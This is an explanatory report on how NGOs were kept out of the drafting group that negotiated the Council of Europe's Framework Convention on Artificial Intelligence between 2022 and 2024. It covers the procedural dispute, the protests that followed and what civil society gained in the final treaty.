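# The exclusion of civil society from drafting the Council of Europe's AI convention

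## Who was writing the treaty, and what part did NGOs have at first?

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty that commits governments to keeping AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, describes it as the first binding international treaty on AI. The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), made up of government delegates, negotiated it from 2022 to 2024, and the treaty opened for signature on 5 September 2024. NGOs, companies and professional associations attended the CAI as observers, without a vote. From January 2023, a smaller group drafted the text, and only states and other possible parties to the treaty could join it. NGOs objected, partly because an earlier committee, which did preparatory work for the treaty, had let them into its working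 groups.

### The Council of Europe and its treaties

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation founded in 1949 and based in Strasbourg. It has had 46 member states since Russia ceased to be a member in March 2022. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights, and the European Court of Human Rights rules on whether states have complied with it. All 27 EU countries also belong to the Council of Europe, but the two organisations have separate institutions. An EU regulation such as the AI Act applies in every EU country once the EU has adopted it, whereas a Council of Europe convention binds only the parties that ratify it.

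Those parties need not be European. Hoxtell points to two earlier conventions that gained support outside Europe, the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime and the data protection treaty Convention 108+. The AI treaty's promoters wanted the same for it. ICC's *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*, a business observer's note on the September 2022 negotiations, names the Budapest Convention as the model for bringing in non-members. Israel and the United States were among the first to sign the finished treaty.

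The Committee of Ministers, in which member governments take the Council of Europe's decisions, starts a convention by setting up a committee of government representatives. It gives that committee terms of reference, which set its task, membership and deadline. Once the committee has a draft, the Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, gives an opinion, and the Committee of Ministers then adopts the text. *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI* reports that the draft AI treaty went to the Assembly on 20 March 2024 and that the Assembly approved its opinion on 18 April. The Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, three of them from Council of Europe members.

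NGOs have their own standing body within the Council of Europe, the Conference of International NGOs (CINGO). It had a non-voting seat on both committees that worked on AI.

### The preparatory committee, 2019 to 2021

The Committee of Ministers set up the first committee, the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), on 11 September 2019. Its terms of reference, the Council of Europe's *Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2019), instructed it to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain, "on the basis of broad multi-stakeholder consultations". Each member state had one vote, and other participants could send representatives but not vote.

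Campaigning NGOs were a small part of CAHAI. The Council of Europe's factsheet *CAHAI Composition* (April 2021) gives a total of 129 representatives. Governments had 53 places, 47 for member states and 6 for observer states. Other Council of Europe bodies had 24, and international organisations had 9. "Internet companies" had 26, and human rights, civil society and academic organisations had 17. These last two labels are loose. The internet companies include trade associations and the engineering body IEEE alongside Apple, Google and Facebook. The civil society and academic group includes the International Chamber of Commerce and a French state research institute, as well as Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, Homo Digitalis and Human Rights Watch.

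They did, however, take part in the detailed work. Observers could join all three of CAHAI's working groups. The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Policy Development Group (CAHAI-PDG)* (2020) allowed for up to 20 experts chosen by member states, plus any participants and observers who expressed interest and would contribute "professionally and continuously". The Legal Frameworks Group, which worked on the possible contents of a treaty, had nearly the same rule. A smaller group on consultation and outreach had 13 state representatives and 10 participants and observers, according to the Council of Europe. Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights NGO, says it worked for more than 18 months in CAHAI's plenaries and in both the policy and the legal group.

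The Policy Development Group contributed to a feasibility study, which CAHAI adopted on 17 December 2020. The study argued for a new binding treaty rather than a non-binding text or an update of existing conventions. The Committee of Ministers took note of it and told CAHAI to work out the elements of a legal framework, which could include a binding instrument.

CAHAI then sought outside views through an online questionnaire, which was open to institutions but not individuals from 30 March to 9 May 2021. Hoxtell's report mentions "over 200 participants" in one place and 260 responses in another. The committee's own count, in the Council of Europe's *Draft analysis of the Multi-Stakeholder Consultation* (2021), is 260 responses and one written contribution. Civil society supplied 31% of the responses, government and public administration 28%, academics and scientists 20% and private business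 19%. Nine in ten responses came from organisations based in Europe.

ECNL's *AI policy, message delivered* presents the results as clear support for a legally binding instrument. ECNL, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, had an interest in that reading, since its legal adviser Francesca Fanucci represented CINGO in the Legal Frameworks Group. But Hoxtell too finds broad support for the binding option. He adds that respondents differed over direct regulation of the private sector and how strong the monitoring should be, and that some companies and technical bodies preferred voluntary or sector-by-sector rules. The results were not binding, and the Legal Frameworks Group received them as a support tool.

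That group matters most for the later dispute, because its work came closest to treaty drafting. The Council of Europe's *Nominations Received for the Working Group* (2021) lists its members as of October 2021. They included experts from 22 member states, ten civil society, professional and academic bodies (among them Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and Global Partners Digital), and six of the partner "internet companies" (among them Microsoft and Intel). The group's co-chairs, Valcke and Villa (2021), explain in *Progress Report* that seven sub-groups each took a topic, such as non-discrimination, transparency or "red lines" for unacceptable uses. The secretariat turned the output of the first five into a confidential set of model provisions, laid out much like a Council of Europe treaty, and the whole group discussed them at a meeting that began on 31 May 2021.

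So NGOs had already worked on treaty-like wording alongside governments, but officials had been careful to say that this was not yet a negotiation. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2021), Jan Kleijssen, the Council of Europe director responsible for the information society, told the group in April 2021 that the exercise was not about drafting a convention, which would come later if the Committee of Ministers so decided. Valcke and Villa likewise stressed that the model provisions were not meant as a basis for negotiations. CAHAI is therefore good evidence that governments could discuss difficult legal questions in front of NGOs, but weaker evidence that they had accepted NGOs in the negotiations themselves.

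CAHAI finished its work in December 2021 with a paper on the possible elements of a legal framework. *The Council of Europe's recommendation for a legal framework on AI* quotes the paper's recommendation of a "legally binding transversal instrument". The Council of Europe uses "transversal" for rules that apply across all fields, as opposed to a separate treaty for policing, health or education. Narrower instruments could follow for particular sectors. According to EU Monitor, the paper also suggested that states consider a duty to set up national supervisory authorities, and that a non-binding model for assessing the impact of AI systems could accompany the treaty.

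Civil society took part in all the meetings for two years, according to *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) by Merve Hickok, Marc Rotenberg and Karine Caunes, who represented the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an NGO with observer status. They write that civil society did not get everything it wanted but saw "substantial progress".

### The negotiating committee

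The CAI replaced CAHAI on 1 January 2022. Unlike CAHAI, it had to "establish an international negotiation process" and produce a legal text by 15 November 2023, under terms of reference set out in the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2021). The framework "can be composed of" a "binding legal instrument of a transversal character", with further instruments for specific sectors, which allowed a binding treaty without requiring one. At its first meeting, in Rome in April 2022, the CAI unanimously recommended a binding instrument open to interested non-member states. The Committee of Ministers asked for one on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert.

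The rules on attendance were close to those of CAHAI.

| Seat in the CAI | Who held it | Vote | Could join the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member states | 46 governments | Yes | Yes |
| Observer states | At first Canada, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico and the United States | No | Yes |
| European Union | Mainly the European Commission | No | Yes |
| Council of Europe bodies | The Parliamentary Assembly, the Commissioner for Human Rights, CINGO and others | No | No |
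| Other international organisations | The OECD, the OSCE, UNESCO and others | No | No |
| Observers | NGOs, companies, professional and academic bodies | No | No |

Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay joined as observer states during the negotiations. For the observers in the bottom row, the terms of reference carried over the organisations that CAHAI had admitted and named 21 of them, including Access Now and the Partnership on AI. Other organisations had to apply. Two NGOs, Fair Trials and the 5Rights Foundation, presented their cases to the heads of the member states' delegations in September 2022 and were admitted. Hoxtell thinks this procedure, which requires the consensus of member states, probably limited the number of NGOs and companies.

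Some organisations with a seat did not send anyone to the Rome meeting. According to the attendance list in the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2022), Microsoft, IBM, AT&T and Telefónica attended, but Apple, Google and Facebook did not. Access Now and Human Rights Watch were also absent, while AlgorithmWatch, Homo Digitalis and the Center for AI and Digital Policy sent representatives. Hoxtell lists Meta, Facebook's parent company, among the private sector participants in the negotiations.

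Under its terms of reference, the CAI was to base its work on "an inclusive consultation process" and, "where relevant", to contribute to strengthening "the role and meaningful participation of civil society in its ...". Hickok and her colleagues later argued in Verfassungsblog that closed drafting was at odds with these terms. The text partly supports them, since it is hard to call participation meaningful if it excludes the main work. But "where relevant" gives the committee considerable discretion, and consultation can take place outside drafting sessions. The terms provided €20,000 a year for working groups but included no rule on who could sit in them, whereas CAHAI's working groups had each had such a rule in writing.

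The early signs were good for the NGOs. In Rome the CAI resolved to take an "inclusive and transparent approach" to the talks, including consultations. It elected the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider as chair and asked him to write a first text, which became known as the zero draft. The committee read through it in Strasbourg from 21 to 23 September 2022. All the participants had received the draft, but the public had not. Representatives of CINGO, the International Commission of Jurists and the Istanbul Bar Association commented on it in the same meeting as the governments.

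### The European Union's late mandate

The September meeting could not get far because more than half of the voting members were unable to take a position. The EU was still negotiating its AI Act, which covered much of the same ground as the proposed treaty, and had not yet decided on what terms it and its member states would take part in the treaty talks. That decision belonged to the Council of the European Union, which is made up of ministers from the 27 member governments and is separate from the Council of Europe. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) on the September session records that neither the European Commission nor any EU member state could express an official position on the zero draft until the EU had settled its negotiating mandate, although they could ask questions.

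Eight civil society organisations protested, at this point against the EU. In a joint statement, summarised in CADE's *Civil society organisations urge EU not to delay development*, they accused the EU of in effect suspending its member states' participation while it dealt with its internal affairs. They accepted that the treaty and the AI Act might overlap, but did not think this justified delaying the treaty.

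The delay itself is more certain than how far it was deliberate. Hoxtell, relying on interviews, writes that Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until they had their mandate, which came in November 2022. Hickok and her colleagues go further, writing in Verfassungsblog that the Commission told its delegates to slow the work until the AI Act was complete. The later timetable fits Hoxtell's version better, since by his account negotiations began in earnest in spring 2023, when the AI Act was still unfinished.

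The lost months made the original deadline unrealistic. The Council of Europe moved it from 15 November 2023 to 30 April 2024 in the CAI's next terms of reference, and the committee finished its draft in March 2024. But the CAI had decided how to organise the negotiations before the EU had its mandate. It created the Drafting Group at the same September 2022 meeting, when the EU's members could still only ask questions about the text.

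## Who closed the drafting group, and why?

The CAI's records show when it closed the drafting, but not which government asked for this. A business observer and a journalist named the United States. They also reported that the CAI never formally agreed to the closure and that the minutes were wrong.

### The September 2022 decision

Thomas Schneider, the CAI's chair, opened the September discussion of working methods by calling for an inclusive approach. According to the Council of Europe's report of the meeting, some delegations preferred a smaller drafting group and wanted to publish a description of the draft only after agreeing its main elements. Others wanted several working groups to work on different parts of the zero draft at the same time, but sceptics thought this would be too hard to coordinate. The committee decided, according to the report, that a Drafting Group of potential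 parties would prepare the convention and report to the Plenary.

The rule admitted observer states such as the United States and Canada. Read literally, it excluded NGOs and companies, but also the Parliamentary Assembly, the Commissioner for Human Rights and organisations such as UNESCO.

Two outside accounts contradict the official version. One is *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, a note by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which had a representative at the September meeting. The other is an article by Luca Bertuzzi for the news site Euractiv, which Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* quotes. The official sources also include a list of decisions and the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2022) on a meeting of the Bureau, the nine-member body that prepares the CAI's sessions.

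| Account | Date | What happened in September 2022 | Who wanted a closed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe, list of decisions | 23 September 2022 | The CAI set up a group of potential parties | Not named |
| Council of Europe, Bureau report | 4 November 2022 | The CAI agreed on such a group | Not named |
| Council of Europe, meeting report | 13 January 2023 | The CAI set up the group after an exchange of views | "Some Delegations" |
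| ICC | January 2023 | No formal approval, but the minutes presented the motion as approved | The United States, with support from Canada and the UK |
| Euractiv, quoted by Statewatch | 17 January 2023 | No formal decision, but the secretariat recorded one | The United States |

"The minutes" could mean either the full meeting report or the list of decisions. The report would be weak evidence on its own, because it came out almost four months after the event and the CAI adopted it "as amended" at the same meeting where observers were contesting the decision. But the list of decisions is dated the last day of the September meeting, records the decision in nearly the same words, and ends with the committee's adoption of the list itself. The Bureau was also planning the Drafting Group's first session by early November. The secretariat is therefore unlikely to have added the decision later in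 response to the complaints.

ICC could still be right about what happened at the three-day meeting. The official documents don't rule out that the secretariat put the proposal on a list of decisions at the end of the meeting, and that delegations adopted the list without being asked to agree on that item. The CAI would then have approved the closed group on paper without clearly approving it in discussion.

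The evidence that the United States made the proposal is fairly strong. ICC, a business body that attended, had no obvious reason to invent the story. Hickok, Rotenberg and Caunes, whose NGO also attended, wrote in Verfassungsblog that the CAI had acted "at the urging of non-Member States", which fits the United States and Canada. The United States was also taking the talks seriously, with eight delegates from the State, Justice and Defense departments on the September list.

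The claim of pressure on the secretariat is weaker. Bertuzzi's anonymous sources said the United States had pressured the officials, who wanted the country to sign the treaty. Jan Kleijssen of the Council of Europe told the Bureau in November about a working visit to the United States, where senior officials had shown great interest in the committee's work. This confirms high-level contact, but not pressure. Since neither the United States nor Canada had a vote, they also needed the member states to agree.

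### The January 2023 challenge

Six organisations wrote to Schneider about the closure: AlgorithmWatch, CINGO, Homo Digitalis, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, Fair Trials and the Istanbul Bar Association. They asked to join the Drafting Group or, at a minimum, to observe it. The CAI discussed their letter at its next Plenary, from 11 to 13 January 2023, where they pressed for passive participation and CINGO's representative stressed its special status within the Council of Europe. According to the Council of Europe's report, four member states supported letting non-state actors observe the drafting more closely. The report does not name the four, but ICC mentions Slovenia and Austria among the sympathetic delegations.

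Schneider first replied that the committee had taken its decision in September, so the voting members would have to consider whether to revise it. The dispute over the minutes mattered in practice because the September decision meant that opponents of a closed group had to win a reversal. Without that decision, supporters would have needed to win approval for a closed group in January.

He agreed that involving non-state actors in treaty negotiations was Council of Europe practice, but said this did not mean opening every step and discussion to everyone. Civil society, academics and industry had been heavily involved in CAHAI, which he described as the first stage of the same process, and CAHAI's findings had gone into the zero draft. A revised draft, he added, also reflected comments that observers had made before and during the September meeting.

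The Council of Europe's list of decisions gives the outcome as "Not to revise" the September decision. According to ICC, support from states such as Slovenia and Austria had led to a discussion about reversing the closure, but the UK and the EU then suggested upholding it, and the other countries unanimously agreed.

If ICC is right, the United States started the closure and Europeans secured it. The EU now had its negotiating mandate, and its member states, including Slovenia and Austria, held most of the votes. Their EU membership may help explain why Slovenia's and Austria's support did not last. *EU participates actively in Council of Europe negotiations* (2023), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reported "significant progress" on working methods in January and did not mention the dispute.

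The observers had earlier objected to an EU suggestion that the committee substantially revise its communications and consultation process. They did so in their joint statement against the EU's delay, which AlgorithmWatch published as *Civil society responds to the Council of Europe Treaty on AI*. The suggestion was a sign of the EU's attitude, but the description of it is the observers' own, and it does not show that the EU already wanted a closed drafting group.

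The CAI still admitted NGOs to the Plenary. At the same January meeting, it accepted four more observers, including the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) and Digitale Gesellschaft Switzerland, under the same limits as other observers.

### How observers could still comment

Along with upholding the decision, the committee endorsed a working method that Schneider had proposed. It was meant to keep observers involved between drafting sessions:

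1. The Plenary would meet before each session of the Drafting Group. Anyone there, including observers, could comment and propose specific wording.
2. The Drafting Group would then meet without the observers.
3. Within a few days, everyone in the Plenary would receive the new draft text and the reasons for the changes.
4. Observers could send comments and further wording until the next Plenary, and raise them again there.

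Biometric Update's *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from process to draft EU AI*, a trade-press summary of Bertuzzi's article, reported that NGOs would not see the final text until the Plenary had adopted it. But under this procedure, they would see each new draft before the Plenary discussed it. They would miss the negotiation itself, so they could not answer a delegate's objection when it came up. A written rationale also need not reveal which government had asked for a change or what it had offered in return.

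The method also worked less well in practice. Hoxtell, who interviewed participants, found that the Drafting Group's documents were classified, which made it hard for observers to consult their members. ICC had told its members in January that it would share the draft as it developed. Observers had little time to comment on each version, and NGOs often repeated their comments aloud in the Plenary to make sure delegates had noted them.

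By mid-2023 the CAI was also moving away from the promised schedule of a Plenary before and after every drafting session. EEAS's *Council of Europe Committee on AI completes a first reading* describes plans for informal drafting meetings in July and September, with the next Plenary on 23 October. According to *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down*, a Euractiv article from June 2023, there would be four or five such meetings, and the CAI had cancelled a Plenary planned for September. Observers would therefore go more than four months without a Plenary while governments worked through the most controversial points.

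Organisations without a seat in the CAI had a more limited way to contribute. In November 2022 a UK member of the Bureau, Blake Bower, asked what consultation the committee should carry out. The Bureau favoured a short questionnaire on HUDERIA, a non-binding method for assessing the risks of AI systems that the CAI was developing alongside the treaty. It reasoned that CAHAI had recently consulted widely.

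All these limits applied to companies too. Meta sent five people to the September meeting, more than any NGO on the list, and both Meta and Microsoft attended in January, but neither could enter the Drafting Group. ICC, which represents business, described the closure as excluding "stakeholders" in general. However, no company signed the January letter. Companies had less reason to protest because, according to Hoxtell, they realised early on that the treaty would cause them few problems.

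### The states' reasons

Government officials told Hoxtell that a states-only group would speed up the negotiations, let states speak more candidly to one another, and stop the leaks of information and positions that had been complicating the talks. Bertuzzi's January article describes the closure as a US request to keep countries' positions from becoming public. The June article links this to the US's wish to narrow the treaty's scope.

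The concern about leaks was well founded. In January 2023 the civil liberties group Statewatch published the zero draft, which the CAI had marked as restricted, and a compilation of comments on it from September 2022. The comments came from governments, companies and NGOs, and included preliminary views from UK officials. But an NGO was not necessarily the source, since government delegations had the draft too.

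Speed is a weaker reason for closing the group, at least as an answer to the observers' fallback request to attend silently. Silent observers do not lengthen a debate, and the biggest delay so far had come from the EU's lack of a mandate. Candour is a better reason, because even silent observers can make delegates more guarded. But meeting in private also makes it harder to hold a government to account at home if it argues for weaker human rights protections.

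None of these three reasons appears in the official summary of Schneider's January reply. He cited the earlier consultation, the new working method and the "long-established practices of intergovernmental cooperation".

### The precedents

Eleven organisations, including CINGO, disputed that last claim in July 2023. They wrote in *Negotiations of Council of Europe [Framework] Convention on AI, Rule of Law* (2023) that the exclusion broke both the committee's terms of reference and established Council of Europe practice. They quoted the CAI's duty to strengthen the "meaningful participation of civil society", but left out the Council of Europe's qualifier, "where relevant". The precedents on Council of Europe practice differ.

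Hickok and her colleagues thought that the CAI had followed the wrong precedent, the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which they say governments drafted shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when police cooperation was the priority. The dates do not support this account of the drafting. The Council of Europe's *Draft Convention on Cyber-crime* (2000), already the 22nd draft, came out in October 2000 with the label "Public version - Declassified". The drafting committee's final text is in the Council of Europe's *Final Activity Report* (2001), a restricted document from May 2001. Only the adoption and the signing ceremony, both in November 2001 according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2001), came after the attacks. The drafters were therefore working from confidential texts before the attacks, although the labels do not show who attended the meetings.

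The second protocol to the same convention, which governments negotiated from 2017 to 2021, is a more useful comparison. Like the AI treaty, it had both a drafting plenary and a smaller drafting group. The Council of Europe's *Protocol negotiations* lists the members as representatives of the convention's state parties and records over ninety sessions. About 150 people attended the plenary in November 2018, and the Council of Europe describes them as representatives of 61 parties and observer states, international organisations and Council of Europe committees. That description does not mention NGOs or companies, and neither does its account of the meetings that finalised the text in 2021.

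Outsiders instead had six rounds of consultation, for which the drafters published parts of the text. In November 2018 the drafters released a provision on video conferencing and allowed almost three months for comments. Outsiders had less time with the complete draft, which, according to the Council of Europe, the drafters decided to publish on 12 April 2021, little more than three weeks before a consultation on 6 May. The CAI was relatively open by comparison, since its observers could speak in every Plenary and receive the drafts, but Schneider had a precedent for keeping them out of the drafting itself.

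The critics' best counterexample is Convention 108+, the updated data protection treaty. Hickok and her colleagues describe its drafting as open and inclusive, with civil society "welcome at the table". They argue that a treaty about fundamental rights should follow this model rather than one designed for police cooperation. But they do not say whether NGOs sat in the sessions where governments settled the wording, and they were campaigning against the CAI's decision when they wrote their account.

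CINGO's experience elsewhere helps their case a little. The Conference of INGOs' *Summary Notes and Decisions Adopted* (2026) records that Tonje Meinich, who chairs the Council of Europe's steering committee on human rights, praised CINGO's contribution "in the drafting groups for new policy documents". So governments do sometimes write texts with NGOs in the room. But policy documents, like CAHAI's preparatory work, carry less risk for a government than a treaty that will bind it.

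## How did NGOs protest, and what did they gain?

NGOs were never admitted to the Drafting Group. They objected to this throughout 2023, but from January they put most of their effort into the content of the treaty. They won some useful wording but lost on their two main demands: that the treaty cover companies as fully as governments, and that it contain no blanket exemption for national security.

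### The protests of 2023

Four observers responded within a week of the January Plenary: the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), AlgorithmWatch, Global Partners Digital and Fair Trials. In their statement of 17 January, which appears in CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), they expressed concern about being excluded after more than two years of work with the Council of Europe and promised to keep commenting on the draft.

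The following week, Statewatch published the zero draft and the comments on it to give the public some view of a process that had shut out civil society. The draft applied only to AI systems run by the public sector. Several delegations had asked for the treaty to cover companies too, but UK officials had not. Switzerland had asked the CAI to publish the draft, and Statewatch noted that the committee had already agreed, so the leak did not prompt that decision.

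The CAI released a revised zero draft at about that time and a fuller working draft in July. This helped the observers, who could not show restricted texts to their members. Global Partners Digital had a seat in the Plenary, but its April comments on the treaty, *First thoughts on the revised zero draft* (2023), relied only on public documents.

On 28 January, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, CAIDP, CINGO, Global Partners Digital, Homo Digitalis and BEUC issued a joint statement, which Access Now published as *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI* (2023). They noted that they were not part of the Drafting Group, but they did not ask to join it. Their eleven requests were about the treaty, which they wanted to cover companies and national security, to ban systems that lead to mass surveillance in policing or migration control, and to require public bodies to assess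 the impact of their AI systems and publish the results. On secrecy, they only pointed to a ruling that week by the EU's Court of Justice on the transparency of committee meetings, and they acknowledged that it did not bind the Council of Europe.

By July, ALLAI, Digitale Gesellschaft Switzerland, Fair Trials and Pour Demain had joined, bringing the group to eleven. According to ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023), the group sent a statement to the CAI's chair and secretariat on 4 July. They wrote that they "deeply regret" the exclusion, which by then applied to informal as well as formal drafting meetings. They still did not ask the CAI to reverse the exclusion. Their eight demands, set out in the copy that Digitale Gesellschaft published, were all about the treaty.

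Some of these demands went further than those of January. The NGOs feared that the drafters were turning established rights into "principles", which each state could then interpret under its own law. They wanted international human rights law to take precedence over domestic law. They also wanted a public register of AI systems that public authorities used or that otherwise posed a high risk. The register would include the results of the impact assessments.

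The July statement drew little outside support. ECNL lists five more organisations, including itself, and seven individuals as endorsers. The CAI does not appear to have replied publicly to either statement.

In September CINGO, backed by seven other observers, addressed national security separately. According to ECNL's summary, CINGO argued that the European Convention on Human Rights has no blanket exemption for national security. The Convention allows governments to restrict certain rights on security grounds, but only if the restriction has a basis in law and is necessary and proportionate. CINGO therefore proposed that the treaty either not mention national security and let courts balance it against rights, or mention it as a ground for restrictions under those same conditions.

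On 23 October 2023 seven Democratic members of the US House of Representatives also called for civil society to have access, in a letter to the Secretary of State, Antony Blinken. The signatories were Pramila Jayapal, Sara Jacobs, Yvette Clarke, Barbara Lee, Adriano Espaillat, Juan Vargas and Jamaal Bowman. They were concerned about reports that the US delegation had called for the removal of NGOs from the drafting, and they urged it to support "full and active participation" by civil society. They pointed out that the United States had supported such participation in 2019, when the OECD drew up its AI principles. They also asked the delegation to support a treaty that covered companies.

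The seven lawmakers asked for more access than the NGOs had requested in July, but they wrote nine months after the CAI had settled the matter. Their letter is not independent evidence of the US role, because its source for that was Bertuzzi's Euractiv article. Blinken does not appear to have replied publicly, and the Drafting Group stayed closed.

### The rival letters of early 2024

By January 2024 the negotiations were nearly over, and the published draft still contained options that would let states exempt companies. On 23 January, CAIDP appealed for support for a "Citizens Declaration" on the talks. A broader coalition then released an open letter to the negotiators meeting in Strasbourg that week. EBU's *Civil society coalition calls for a comprehensive AI Convention* (2024) dates the letter to 25 January. CAIDP signed it, but AlgorithmWatch and ECNL collected the signatures.

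The coalition asked negotiators to cover the public and private sectors equally and to reject blanket exemptions for national security and defence. It did not mention the Drafting Group. This narrower message attracted far more support than the earlier statements. In *Europe’s Approach to AI regulation*, AlgorithmWatch counted more than 30 organisations at the launch. ECNL's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024) lists 101 in its 5 March version, including public broadcasters, journalists' and public service unions, and even EUROMIL, a federation of military associations and trade unions.

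The coalition argued that companies supply most AI systems and often use them too, so a treaty that left them out would miss much of the harm. It also argued that nothing justified unconditionally exempting security and defence from the safeguards that international, European and national law usually impose. AlgorithmWatch added in *The Council of Europe's Convention on AI* that "national security" was vague enough to cover facial recognition in public spaces, border control and the scanning of social media profiles.

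To accommodate the United States, CAIDP's president, Merve Hickok, and the diplomacy scholar John Shattuck suggested in *Time for An International Treaty on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the treaty should cover companies, but that a country with difficulties could get more time or an exemption when it ratified. Narrowing the treaty itself would lower the standard for everyone. They also noted that the United States, the UK and Japan had all endorsed the OECD principles, which did not distinguish between public and private AI.

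Supporters of a similar campaign in Canada told their government that leaving companies out of the convention would violate the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, according to CADE's *Canadian civil society and experts rally against private sector carve-outs*.

The Chamber of Progress, the Developers Alliance and the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA), all US technology associations, took the opposite side in a letter to Blinken on 24 January, the day before the open letter. Politico reported that they were responding to a letter from CAIDP. SIIA reposted the Politico item under the headline *Tech Industry Coalition Urges Blinken to Resist Private Sector Carveouts*, which reverses the associations' position. They wanted the treaty to contain no binding rules for companies.

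Their letter, which SIIA (2024) published, made three main arguments:

- US lawmakers were still deciding how to regulate AI, with hundreds of bills in Congress and more than 170 in the states. The government should not hand that decision to "an unelected European body".
- Binding rules could conflict with President Biden's executive order on AI and with the voluntary commitments that leading companies had made to the White House.
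- Europeans might use the treaty against American companies. Five of the six companies that the EU had designated as "gatekeepers" under its Digital Markets Act were American, and none was European.

The point about timing is the strongest, because a treaty commitment would have limited what Congress could later decide. But the associations overstated the loss of control. The treaty would bind the United States only if the country ratified it, and American officials were in the Drafting Group, while the NGOs were not. Hickok and Shattuck noted that the treaty also let each country choose how to implement it. The Digital Markets Act is an EU law rather than a Council of Europe one, although EU countries make up more than half of the Council of Europe's members.

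The associations probably did not change the American position. Hoxtell found that the United States had insisted from the start that it could accept binding rules only for public uses of AI, including use by companies working for public bodies. AlgorithmWatch's director, Matthias Spielkamp, thought it very likely that lobbying money had helped weaken both this treaty and the EU's AI Act. But Hoxtell's interviewees described companies as fairly passive in the treaty talks and attributed the US position mainly to the limits of the president's powers.

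### What the NGOs gained

The observers gained no more access than the working method of January 2023 allowed. Hoxtell, citing the European Commission and an NGO representative, reports that the Commission at first favoured open drafting with civil society but gave way when some EU member states sided with the United States and the UK. If the Commission had given way by January 2023, this account is compatible with ICC's report that the EU supported the closure that month.

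The NGOs had mixed results on the treaty's content. The table compares their main demands from July 2023 with the final treaty, as Hoxtell and CAIDP describe it.

| Demand in July 2023 | Final treaty |
|---|---|
| Cover public and private bodies | Covers public authorities and companies acting for them, but each party chooses how to deal with other companies |
| No exemption for defence or national security | Excludes defence, and lets parties exclude national security activities on condition that they respect international law |
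| Mandatory impact assessments | Article 16 requires parties to assess the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| Criteria for banning unacceptable AI systems | Parties must assess whether a ban or moratorium is needed |
| Effective remedies | Parties must provide remedies for human rights violations and procedural safeguards |
| Independent oversight in each country and at the Council of Europe | Parties must set up independent national oversight, and a Conference of the Parties will follow up |

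A treaty provision that matches an NGO demand does not prove that the NGOs secured it. For example, CAHAI had already worked on impact assessment and national supervision in 2021.

Better evidence comes from Hoxtell's study, which the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi) published in November 2025. He credits civil society with three gains: the impact assessment duty in Article 16, language in the explanatory report, and the condition on the national security exemption. He based the study on seven interviews from July and August 2025, with one government negotiator, two members of the CAI's Bureau, one AI expert, and one representative each from an NGO, the European Commission and a company.

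For Article 16 and the security condition, Hoxtell cites only the interview with the NGO representative, who may have overestimated the NGOs' influence. The government negotiator confirmed in general terms that NGOs had affected governments' positions and the language of the treaty, and above all the explanatory report, which is the treaty's official commentary. The best-supported gain is one of the smallest. Both the NGO and the Commission interviewees recalled that the EU had openly backed calls for the explanatory report to cover environmental assessments. The report creates no obligations of its own, but Hoxtell notes that the European Court of Human Rights could consult it when interpreting the treaty.

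The security condition is weaker than either of CINGO's proposals. It requires exempt activities to respect international law, including human rights obligations, which already binds states. Still, it makes it harder for a government to present the exemption as permission to ignore those obligations.

NGOs made these gains through the channels the CAI had left open. In the Plenary, EU representatives responded to NGOs' comments, explained the Commission's position and accepted some proposals. But short deadlines and restricted documents limited how well observers could comment.

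NGOs also had some support from the Parliamentary Assembly. Its April 2024 opinion on the draft regretted that the treaty did not cover public and private actors equally, and proposed tighter limits on the security exemption. In *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty, but Concerns Remain*, CAIDP congratulated the Assembly for listening to civil society. But the adopted treaty still let each party decide how to treat companies.

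On 17 May 2024, the day the Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty, CINGO's president told the ministers that civil society was frustrated with the AI convention and two other projects, a reform of the European Social Charter system and a study on environmental rights. According to the text published by the Conference of INGOs (2024), all three had begun with a strong commitment that was "watered down considerably during the drafting process". The president did not blame the closed Drafting Group in particular.

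### Observers' access since 2024

The CAI published its HUDERIA risk assessment method in November 2024. The CAI's mandate ended in December 2025, and the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET) took over. CDNET looks after the treaty until the Conference of the Parties is set up, and is writing further guidance on HUDERIA.

Observers have much the same position in CDNET as they had in the CAI. The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025) gives CINGO a non-voting seat and allows other NGOs to apply to be observers. The Council of Europe "welcomes and promotes the widest participation of civil society", but the committee's duty to strengthen "meaningful engagement" with it again applies only "where relevant".

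Observers from the CAI had to apply through a written procedure to keep their places, and CDNET admitted 24 of them, according to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026) on the committee's first Plenary in April. The committee held hearings for new applicants. The resulting list has 34 organisations, including CAIDP, Global Partners Digital, Homo Digitalis and AlgorithmWatch's Swiss branch. Access Now, BEUC, Fair Trials and Digitale Gesellschaft signed the July 2023 statement but are not on the list, possibly because they did not apply.

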